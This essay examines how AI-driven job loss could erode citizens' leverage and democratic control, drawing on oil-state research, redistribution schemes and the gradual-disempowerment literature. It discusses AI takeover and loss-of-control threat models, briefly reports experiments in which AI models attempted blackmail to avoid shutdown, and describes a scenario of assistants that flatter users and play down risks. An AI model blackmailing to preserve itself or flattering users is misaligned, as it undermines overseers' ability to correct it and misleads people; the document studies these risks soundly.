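According to Ross's 2013 review, oil's clearest effect is to help dictatorships survive. There is less evidence that it brings down democracies. In the 2001 study, oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and the predicted harm was much greater in poor countries than in rich ones. This evidence suggests that AI income would make it harder for citizens of a dictatorship to win power, but that citizens of an established democracy would have a good chance of keeping it.

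Norway is the most hopeful case, because it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the income into a fund for the public. But Norway still needed its citizens' work. Its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of national output in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait, and its people went on working, paying taxes and striking. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but no country so far can show whether a democracy would survive if its citizens lost the leverage their work gives them.

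Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat people with little political power. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

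Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend oil money on the public when they fear for their own survival, and keep it for themselves when they don't. This fits the model if *p* and *s* stand for the chance of a revolt and the damage it would do, instead of those of a strike. Their argument also means that the Omani result might not be repeated where machines guard the ruler. Omanis had better health care than Equatorial Guineans but no more ability to replace their ruler, so generous public spending alone is poor evidence that citizens have kept their power.

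### How inequality can weaken democracy first

Citizens could lose much of their influence long before strikes stop working. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop that starts when the gains from AI go to a few people while human labour loses value. High inequality gives the rich more political influence and encourages corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality, so inequality grows. They warn that a shock such as mass job displacement could speed this up, and that society might settle into a state with far larger income gaps and less political influence for ordinary people.

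The United States shows signs of the first half of this loop. According to figures Boix cites, the richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. If AI companies need only a small part of the workforce, Boix expects them to resist the public spending on health and education that earlier employers supported. The winners from automation might then be able to block redistribution despite being a small minority of voters.

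Boix finds little evidence so far that rising inequality has reversed democracy in rich countries. When an economic shock hurts most voters, politicians have a reason to offer them compensation, and growth provides money to pay for it. Boix is more worried about poorer countries. They may lose industries as companies move automated production closer to their customers, and they more often lack elections that could force a government to respond. Von Knebel cites a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that started to decline avoided a complete breakdown.

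Bell and Korinek's proposals to address both inequality and democracy include support for unions, tax reform so that hiring a person costs no more than buying a machine, competition policy, limits on the political influence of wealth, and participatory budgeting, in which citizens decide how to spend part of the public budget. In the model, unions raise *p* by making it easier to organise a strike. That helps a great deal while a strike can stop production, but hardly at all once *s* is close to zero. Limits on political donations don't depend on anyone having a job, so they would remain useful under strong scalable automation.

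### How deep institutions run

The argument so far has left out that elites may share even when they don't have to, because they believe it is right or have never known anything else. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht distinguishes three views of how far these beliefs and habits would protect people after full automation.

On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy merely cover a system of threats, and workers will lose everything that costs the owners money once nobody needs their work. Their spending power wouldn't save them, because owners can buy the economy's output themselves. If a government taxes owners and gives the money to people who spend it at the owners' companies, the owners only get back money they could have kept.

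The "deep utopia" view is that people want to look after each other and will do so if there is enough for everyone. Leicht attributes it to Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI. In Leicht's account, Mechanize argues that societies have given a growing share of their resources to welfare and charity for centuries, and that AI would make the necessities of a good life so cheap that even small payments could cover them.

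Leicht takes the historical trend seriously because it survived at least one large loss of citizens' leverage. When armies became smaller and more technical, governments depended less on ordinary men's willingness to fight, but they did not withdraw the vote or dismantle the welfare state. This is evidence against the thin veneer view. However, the same people still worked and paid taxes, so they had lost only part of their usefulness to governments.

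Leicht is less convinced that a good life would become cheap. A medieval peasant's standard of living would cost very little today, but nobody sells it. Products get better and more expensive, and services that are hard to make more efficient can stay expensive. Even small payments can be cut. Leicht points out that the American government cut foreign aid through USAID, its development agency, although aid was a small part of spending and did a lot of good. But the recipients were foreigners who could not vote in American elections. Citizens of an automated country would start in a stronger position, as long as their votes still decided who governed.

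Leicht favours a "thick veneer" view, in which institutions would work well for some time after full automation because laws, habits and beliefs change slowly. But people who had always lived on their capital would gradually forget why they were supporting everyone else. Cuts would follow, and by then the recipients would have no leverage to reverse them.

Carvalho explains how the habits might fade. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants but dealt every day with stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths, and owed them certain duties. A wealthy family with enough robots could produce its own food, clothing and buildings without employing anyone or buying much. It would rarely meet people outside its own class, and the state would have few transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

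The transfers to the old and the disabled that Trammell and Ho cite are the best evidence against the thin veneer view, since elites who gave only to people they needed would give these groups little. They are weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works, because pensioners and disabled people now vote alongside workers, who may expect to join them. A 40-year-old nurse who supports generous pensions is partly voting for her own future, and perhaps for parents she would otherwise have to support. Leicht similarly describes today's welfare as a shared pool of risks. Robot owners wouldn't lose their robots by growing old, so they would have less reason to see welfare as insurance for themselves, though they might still feel sympathy for everyone else.

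These three views can't be tested directly, because no country has run without its people's work. The thick veneer view fits the available evidence best. Transfers to the old have survived even though pensioners can't strike, and Norway's institutions handled oil wealth well, so institutions do more than reflect who can threaten whom. But all existing institutions have operated among people who needed each other. The thick veneer view is also the hardest to refute in time, because permanent institutions and slowly decaying ones would look much the same in the first decades after full automation.

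### Which schemes would replace lost leverage

If citizens can't rely on goodwill for ever, they need something that owners can't easily take away. Trammell and Ho rank the main ways of sharing income after AGI by how much control over capital they give to citizens. The ranking doesn't depend on how much each scheme pays or how governments would fund it.

| Scheme, from least control to most | Citizens' control over capital | What citizens could do if payments stopped |
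|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | None | Appeal to the donors |
| Universal basic income | They elect the government that taxes and regulates companies | Vote for another government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf | Vote for a government that would run the fund differently |
| Universal basic capital | They own shares and may vote at company meetings | Sue, or vote against the directors |
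| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | They can also direct, stop or destroy particular machines | Switch the machines off |

A basic income adds nothing to the power citizens already have as voters. If elections stopped mattering, the payment would depend on goodwill, as philanthropy does. People need an income whatever happens to their leverage, so this isn't a reason to reject the policy. But a basic income would leave them relying entirely on institutions that their work now helps to protect.

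A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state influence companies as a shareholder. Trammell and Ho note that a democratically controlled fund might use its votes more effectively than millions of small shareholders could. But if Andersen and Ross are right, oil became harmful to democracy when governments captured the income, and a large AI fund would give a government the same kind of income. Voters in a country like Norway could probably keep control of the fund, but a government that had already begun to escape its voters' control could use it to pay its supporters and security forces.

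Universal basic capital avoids giving the government control of all the income. It could also restore some of the common interest that work provides now. If every citizen owned shares, a law that cancelled small shareholdings would set a precedent that threatened large ones too, so the rich would have reason to oppose it. Boix proposes giving people capital at birth and letting them spend only the returns, which would stop them from selling it in a bad year. But the shares must carry voting rights, since a company can issue shares that pay dividends but carry no votes. Because share ownership is a legal right, it would also be worth little if courts no longer restrained those who control the machines.

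Only the kill switch works like a strike, because it would let citizens withdraw their capital as striking workers withdraw their labour. In the model, if output is 1,000, the demand is 20 and there is a 50 per cent chance that people would use the switches, the switches would need to cover a little more than 4 per cent of output. New machines would need switches too, because owners could otherwise build more machines without them until the machines with switches no longer mattered.

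Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. A switch that lets citizens stop a power station could also let a hacker, a hostile government or an angry individual stop it. They use the kill switch mainly to show what full control over capital would mean. They compare widespread control of capital with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects even people who don't own guns. But von Knebel found little relation between armed citizens and democracy, which makes the comparison less encouraging. Millions of people with switches would also need a way to agree on when to use them, as workers do through unions when they strike.

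Universal basic capital with voting rights comes closest to replacing labour leverage among the schemes a government could introduce under existing laws. It would give citizens a claim that doesn't depend on each year's budget, and votes in the companies that produce their income. It would not let them stop production if both courts and elections failed. Citizens would also need to obtain it while they still had leverage, since owners who no longer needed workers would have little reason to hand over a large part of their capital. In the example with 20 machines, they would need to obtain it before machines can do the last 4 per cent of tasks. Until then, a strike would still stop everything, even after wages have collapsed.

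## Does replacing workers with AI mean losing control to AI?

Citizens can bargain with the owners of machines only if the owners control the machines. If AI systems ran companies and ministries in ways that nobody could redirect, a strike or a vote would put pressure on people who could not make the changes demanded. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this could happen, with generally capable AI displacing human labour and people losing their autonomy as a result. If displacement does lead to that loss of autonomy, it is an early stage of losing control to AI.

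*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that replacing workers with AI means losing control to AI. In its scenario, people lose influence because companies, governments and individuals choose AI over people for one function after another. No AI system plots against anyone, and each may do roughly what its user asked.

### Why economies and states serve people now

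Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees they will. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The paper calls this explicit alignment, where alignment means how well a system satisfies what people want. Implicit alignment arises because these systems run on human work. A town gets its coffee without anyone planning the supply, because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for their own pay, and customers can afford coffee because they earn money from other useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, so most firms have to make things that people want.

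Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. AI would weaken both kinds. A company whose business disgusts most graduates has trouble recruiting today, but it could staff itself with AI. Boycotts would lose force as consumers' share of spending fell.

Workers and taxpayers have leverage over rulers, and states also depend on the judgement of the people who work for them. A benefits officer can bend a rule that would leave a family without food, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced them, the rule or order might simply take effect. Lawmakers who relied on AI to draft and interpret laws could also end up with laws that few people understood.

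Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas have always needed living people to pass them on, so a creed that told its followers to stop eating would die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

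### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy influences the state, which could make it harder for voters to use the state to correct an economy that no longer serves them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Governments eventually restricted smoking, so a society can correct itself, though slowly. This might be harder if voters, officials and journalists had less influence than they had over tobacco.

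Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. A basic income, for example, would make people depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures that would lead firms to adopt AI even if their managers had doubts. A freight company might face all of them:

- **Competitive pressure:** rivals use AI to plan routes and set prices faster than the company's managers can meet.
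- **Scalability:** the company can copy a good AI dispatcher overnight, but needs years to train a human one.
- **Governance gaps:** a human dispatcher comes with a minimum wage, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI has few equivalent costs.
- **Anticipatory disinvestment:** young people stop training as dispatchers once they expect AI to take over. Fewer people can then do the job, which makes automation more likely.

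All four also help to explain ordinary job displacement. For people to lose control, competition must also reward the freight company for letting AI decide which warehouses to buy and which contracts to sign, without closely checking its decisions. In its profile of *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines company boards that go against their AI's advice and see the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was far better. Such a board still has the legal right to overrule the AI, but using it would do the company too much financial harm.

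### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people decide how to use 90 of an economy's 100 units of output. After decades of growth, output is 10,000 and people decide how to use 500. They have more than five times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent might go into computing centres and calculations whose purpose no person understands.

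In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI-run firms might outbid them for land and energy, much as Barnett fears, or suppliers might stop serving customers who account for little of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes relative disempowerment, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but no longer have much effect on where civilisation is heading. This would be hard to notice, because output and incomes would be growing and elections might continue. The paper counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover their influence. By that standard, a country that delegates a great deal to AI has not permanently lost control as long as it could take the decisions back.

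### Would the owners of AI stay in charge?

The online critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that wealth would become very concentrated, but people would still own it. If people no longer earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition from newly built systems might push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax the income and give it to people.

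Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Something similar could happen if capital that AI systems manage without supervision grew faster than capital that people supervise. If 1 per cent of all capital is unsupervised and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other 99 per cent grows by 5 per cent, the two will be equal after about 99 years. If the unsupervised part grows by 15 per cent a year, this takes about 50 years.

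The critique's answer is that owners can stop supervising too. Someone who lets AI invest their money without checks can earn the same return as any other unsupervised fund, and still owns the proceeds. This protects their income, but they give up control of how the money is used. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a similar legal form. People would own "algorithmic corporations" run by AI systems, so that courts could trace each AI's actions to a human owner and also penalise the corporation itself. Owners might know as little about their corporation's decisions as most people know about the companies in their pension fund. As long as courts enforced their claims, owners could withdraw the profits and spend them as they liked, but they would not control the money that stayed in the corporation.

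The critique also questions how competition could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, because truthful AI systems would warn them in time and so small a group could probably agree to stop. The critique's rough guess, after a couple of days' work, is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Other guesses differ widely. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to its extinction.

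The critique also tries to build the best case for the opposing view, which its author finds more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 competing AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who worry about this deploy less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they lose wealth and influence to people who don't worry. The author doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, since developers would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem and would probably either solve it or fail badly.

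All these scenarios need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption of uninterrupted progress. If AI stayed at today's level for a long time, people would keep many of the roles they lose in these scenarios.

For most citizens, it may make little difference whether a few people or AI systems hold the power they have lost, but the remedies differ. Spreading ownership and limiting political donations can reduce the concentration of power among people, but neither helps if AI no longer does what any owner wants.

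### Would losing control be bad?

The critique compares letting humans make big decisions when wiser AI is available to letting a 10-year-old make them. It argues that if AI were well aligned, handing decisions over could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want.

A related argument is that people could trade with AI systems even if the systems' aims differed from theirs. People would still own land, companies and shares, and could live off these assets, as retired people live off savings. The decline of the English aristocracy supports this view, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse after their class lost power, and industrial development made most other people better off. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight, in which case human influence would not be the only thing that mattered.

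The trade argument works only while somebody enforces property rights. AI systems, which don't grow old and retire, might have no reason to uphold laws that mainly protect weaker people with less and less to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society under benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but worries that people could hand over control unintentionally and in a way few would endorse. If people handed over control deliberately and could take it back, they could at least find out whether the optimists were right.

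### Four combinations of jobs and control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Losing a job to AI is closest to incapacitation, but people can be disenfranchised even if their jobs are secure.

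To see how jobs and control can come apart, imagine a government office where 1,000 staff decide claims for disability benefit. After it adopts AI, any of four things could happen:

| Outcome | Staff | How the office works |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and control both kept | 1,000 | AI finds documents and drafts letters, and staff make the decisions |
| Jobs lost, control kept | 50 | AI decides claims under rules that parliament wrote; auditors check a sample and can overturn decisions or shut the system down |
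| Jobs kept, decisions handed to AI | 1,000 | AI recommends a decision; staff have two minutes for each claim and approve almost everything |
| Jobs and control both lost | 0 | AI decides claims and rewrites the rules to meet a spending target; nobody knows how to run the office without it |

An office could replace 95 per cent of its staff with AI and still keep control if auditors can overturn the AI's decisions, while another could keep all its staff and lose control because they approve whatever the AI recommends. A minister who looked only at staff numbers would worry about the first office and overlook the second.

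Whole countries could differ in the same way. If people lived on dividends and their elected representatives could still change what AI did, the country would have kept control despite losing its jobs. This might not last, because citizens who could no longer strike would depend on elections and courts alone. Mass job loss therefore makes losing control more likely, but doesn't amount to it.

A country could also hand over decisions to AI while most people still had jobs, and this may happen first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If AI made these teams more productive but steered them away from what people would otherwise have chosen, important work could drift away from human values while everyone on the team kept their job. Firms' slowness to reorganise protects jobs more than it protects control,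 because an official can start relying on a chatbot's advice without any reorganisation.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of control, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. Even these would need careful interpretation. If the benefits staff approve 99 per cent of the AI's recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the staff may have stopped reading them. Auditors could find out by planting claims with known errors and counting how many the staff catch. They could also test whether the office can work for a week without the system.

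### Concerns with no counterpart in the jobs debate

A debate about control has to consider an AI system's goals, but a debate about displaced workers can ignore them, because even a perfectly obedient machine with no aims of its own can put someone out of work. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories in a way that no person fully controls or observes. They cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Protecting people from a system that worked against its owners would take technical research, testing and a reliable way to stop the system. Neither a basic income nor a shareholding would provide that protection.

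Automated AI research could also matter a great deal while barely affecting employment. If a company replaced all 500 of its researchers, the change would be too small to notice in a national workforce of 170 million. But each model could then help build a more capable one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and people might no longer understand how the newest model was built.

Part of this process is already under way. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to company figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent acceleration in its research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage that month at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding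 shares.

Automating an army would eliminate soldiers' jobs, but this is the smaller concern. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to avoid antagonising its own security forces too much, or the part of the population they come from. Automated forces would remove that limit, along with the chance that a soldier would refuse an order. A commander whose machines obeyed could have more power over the population than any earlier ruler, and if the machines disobeyed, people might have no force capable of stopping them. Retraining former soldiers would not reduce either danger.

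### Keeping people in powerful roles

Whittlestone suggests asking whether people should keep certain kinds of job so that humanity retains important forms of power, for example in politics, the economy and infrastructure. This differs from protecting jobs to spare workers hardship, which gives no clear reason to put a judge's job ahead of a translator's. The judge's job matters more for keeping human control because a judge can rule against the government.

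Protecting workers' incomes and keeping human control also call for different policies. A good pension may satisfy a translator who loses work to AI. Paying judges to stay at home while AI decided their cases would protect their incomes but not human control of the courts. Human control also doesn't depend on a particular judge keeping the post, as long as another person takes it. It doesn't require many jobs, whereas supporting wages with Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" would.

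Whittlestone thinks people might be more willing to support such restrictions if they believed humanity's control over the world was at stake. Like Trammell and Ho, Whittlestone distinguishes giving people an income from giving them power. Whittlestone also sees a possible alliance with groups that already worry about people at the margins of society, such as disabled people and those without technical skills. These groups also want people to have power that doesn't depend on having a job.

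A judge who signs whatever AI drafts is in the same position as the benefits staff with two minutes for each claim, so giving a human the job title wouldn't be enough. People in these roles would need enough time, advice from more than one source, and protection if they reject the AI's recommendation. All of this costs money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people give up by following a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get around it. They also warn that countries that accept such costs could fall behind those that don't. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

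### The November 2026 dispute among AI company leaders

Until recently, people in the AI industry discussed handing control to AI mostly among themselves. In *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November 2026, Ruxandra Teslo described a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. This person expected AI to rule over people permanently, and thought this was at least better than everyone dying.

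Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. In Ball's view, people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject the idea and published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that the views were personal and not necessarily OpenAI's.

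The dispute became more personal on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

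Rival executives had already argued against ceding control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they were building. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Axios stood by its report.

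Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that deployment might have to slow down or stop if AI severely disrupted jobs, or if it helped build its successors without adequate human supervision. He thus treated job displacement and loss of control as separate dangers.

Driving a car is clearly a task rather than a form of governing, but the distinction is less clear for deciding a disability claim. AI could decide such a claim from start to finish, yet the decision is also part of how a state governs. If AI completed enough tasks of this kind, it could do much of the work of government without anyone having decided that it should govern.

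Commentators disagree about whether Amodei's denial settles the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mowshowitz still thinks that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence is at least as bad. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

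Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should stay in control, so the executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. They compete for customers and political support, and all three of their companies are building AI that does more work with less supervision. How often people can still overrule these systems would be better evidence of the executives' intentions than what they say about free will.

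### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. As the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

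1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of these guardrails is about employment. The benefits office with 50 auditors could satisfy the first guardrail, while the office where 1,000 staff approve almost everything would not. Burnham mainly worried about AI that builds its successors with little or no human involvement, which could happen without much change in the number of jobs.

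The first guardrail may be the hardest to guarantee. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to Burnham the day before. In the passages Faisal quotes, they said that no known method ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques would work for more capable systems. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

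## Can institutions adapt fast enough?

Britain plans to spend 2027 seeking agreement on its Manchester Compact. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the pace METR estimated, they will make as much progress that year as they previously made in about two. Laws on unemployment benefit and training also take years to write, but AI has displaced workers much more slowly than it has improved. Whether institutions can adapt fast enough therefore depends on whether they are responding to job displacement or to advances in AI itself.

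### Two slow recoveries

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory workers in 1845. Wages did not begin to catch up until 1840, when someone who had started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

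Allen's explanation is that the new technology raised the demand for capital. The profit rate doubled, and capital's share of national income rose from about 20 per cent to more than 40. Owners saved and invested much of this income, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation follows a similar course, except that wages collapse rather than stagnate, and start to recover after about nine years, much sooner than British wages did.

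Not all historians accept that there was a pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in these figures, so that workers gained more than owners. Allen finds his estimates unconvincing. Other scholars attribute the pause to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, Parliament could have shortened the pause by repealing the Corn Laws sooner, but few of the people who went hungry could vote.

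American towns that lost factories to Chinese imports also recovered slowly, even though their residents could vote, claim unemployment benefit and use a federal programme designed for them. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the most exposed areas still had lower employment and lower incomes in 2019, nine years after the growth in imports levelled off. They estimate that competition from China reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline since 2000. They also found that 86 per cent of this loss showed up as a fall in overall employment, because few of the lost jobs reappeared in other industries.

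Economists had expected people to move to places with more jobs, but Bertrand (2021) observes in *Comments and Discussion* that this broadly failed to happen. Those who did move were mostly immigrants and younger adults, according to Brookings' summary of the research, *On the persistence of the China shock*.

Neither public aid nor cheaper goods made up for the losses. Exposed areas received more unemployment benefit at first, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* shows that the extra payments had disappeared by about 2013, although employment had not recovered. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped some recipients, but Brookings describes its effect on average incomes in these areas as "vanishingly small". The programme probably reached too few people to offset losses on that scale. Autor and colleagues conclude that many areas ended up poorer in absolute terms, even on generous assumptions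 about how much consumers gained from Chinese imports.

These precedents suggest that displacement can cause decades of harm even when the economy as a whole still needs workers. They are also evidence against relying on wages and migration alone to repair that harm.

Neither precedent shows whether institutions could adapt to full automation. British factories needed more and more workers, and Americans who were willing to move could find jobs elsewhere. Both shocks gave people time to catch up, whereas AI might keep taking over new tasks. If it affected every region at once, moving would not help, although legislators would find the problem harder to ignore. More capital got wages rising again in Victorian Britain, but it would not do so under full automation, because employers would no longer need people for any task.

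### Forecasts that missed AI progress but not its effect on jobs

Institutions can prepare for change if they expect it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

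Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. They reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

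Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent. The actual score was 40.7 per cent. The survey's forecasts were also close on most other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on cybersecurity. Todd's own forecast of 225 billion dollars in revenue for AI companies in 2026 may turn out too high.

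Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now. An employment ministry that planned around the usual forecasts in early 2025 would have been ready for 2026, but an agency that tests AI models would have fallen behind by doing the same. Still, it is easy to forecast little change while little is changing, so 18 months of little change are weak evidence that anyone would foresee a sudden fall in wages.

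### The case that ordinary institutions have time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on jobs by comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. A normal technology can still have major effects. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan expects AI to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but over decades.

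The lecture divides the process into four stages: developers improve their models, companies build products from them, early users try the products, and organisations rearrange their work around the technology. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The real advantage of electricity was that it could bring power to any part of the building, so owners could arrange the factory around an assembly line. Developing this advantage took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws. If AI follows the same course, legislators will have as long to adapt as employers do.

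AI's unreliability is one reason for the delay. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an AI agent handles 70 per cent of insurance claims correctly. If it always gets the same kinds of claim right, the insurer can hand those over to it, but if it might fail on any claim, somebody has to check them all. Even good AI may not remove jobs quickly. By Narayanan's account, AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and the number of human translators has stayed about the same.

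In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) dispute the fear that coding agents will cause mass layoffs. They chose software as their main test because AI is most advanced there. In the July lecture, Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of an engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and both may grow as code becomes easier to produce.

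*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, or making society better able to absorb harm, over drastic measures against superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, allowing only a few licensed companies to develop AI could increase the inequality that new technologies often bring.

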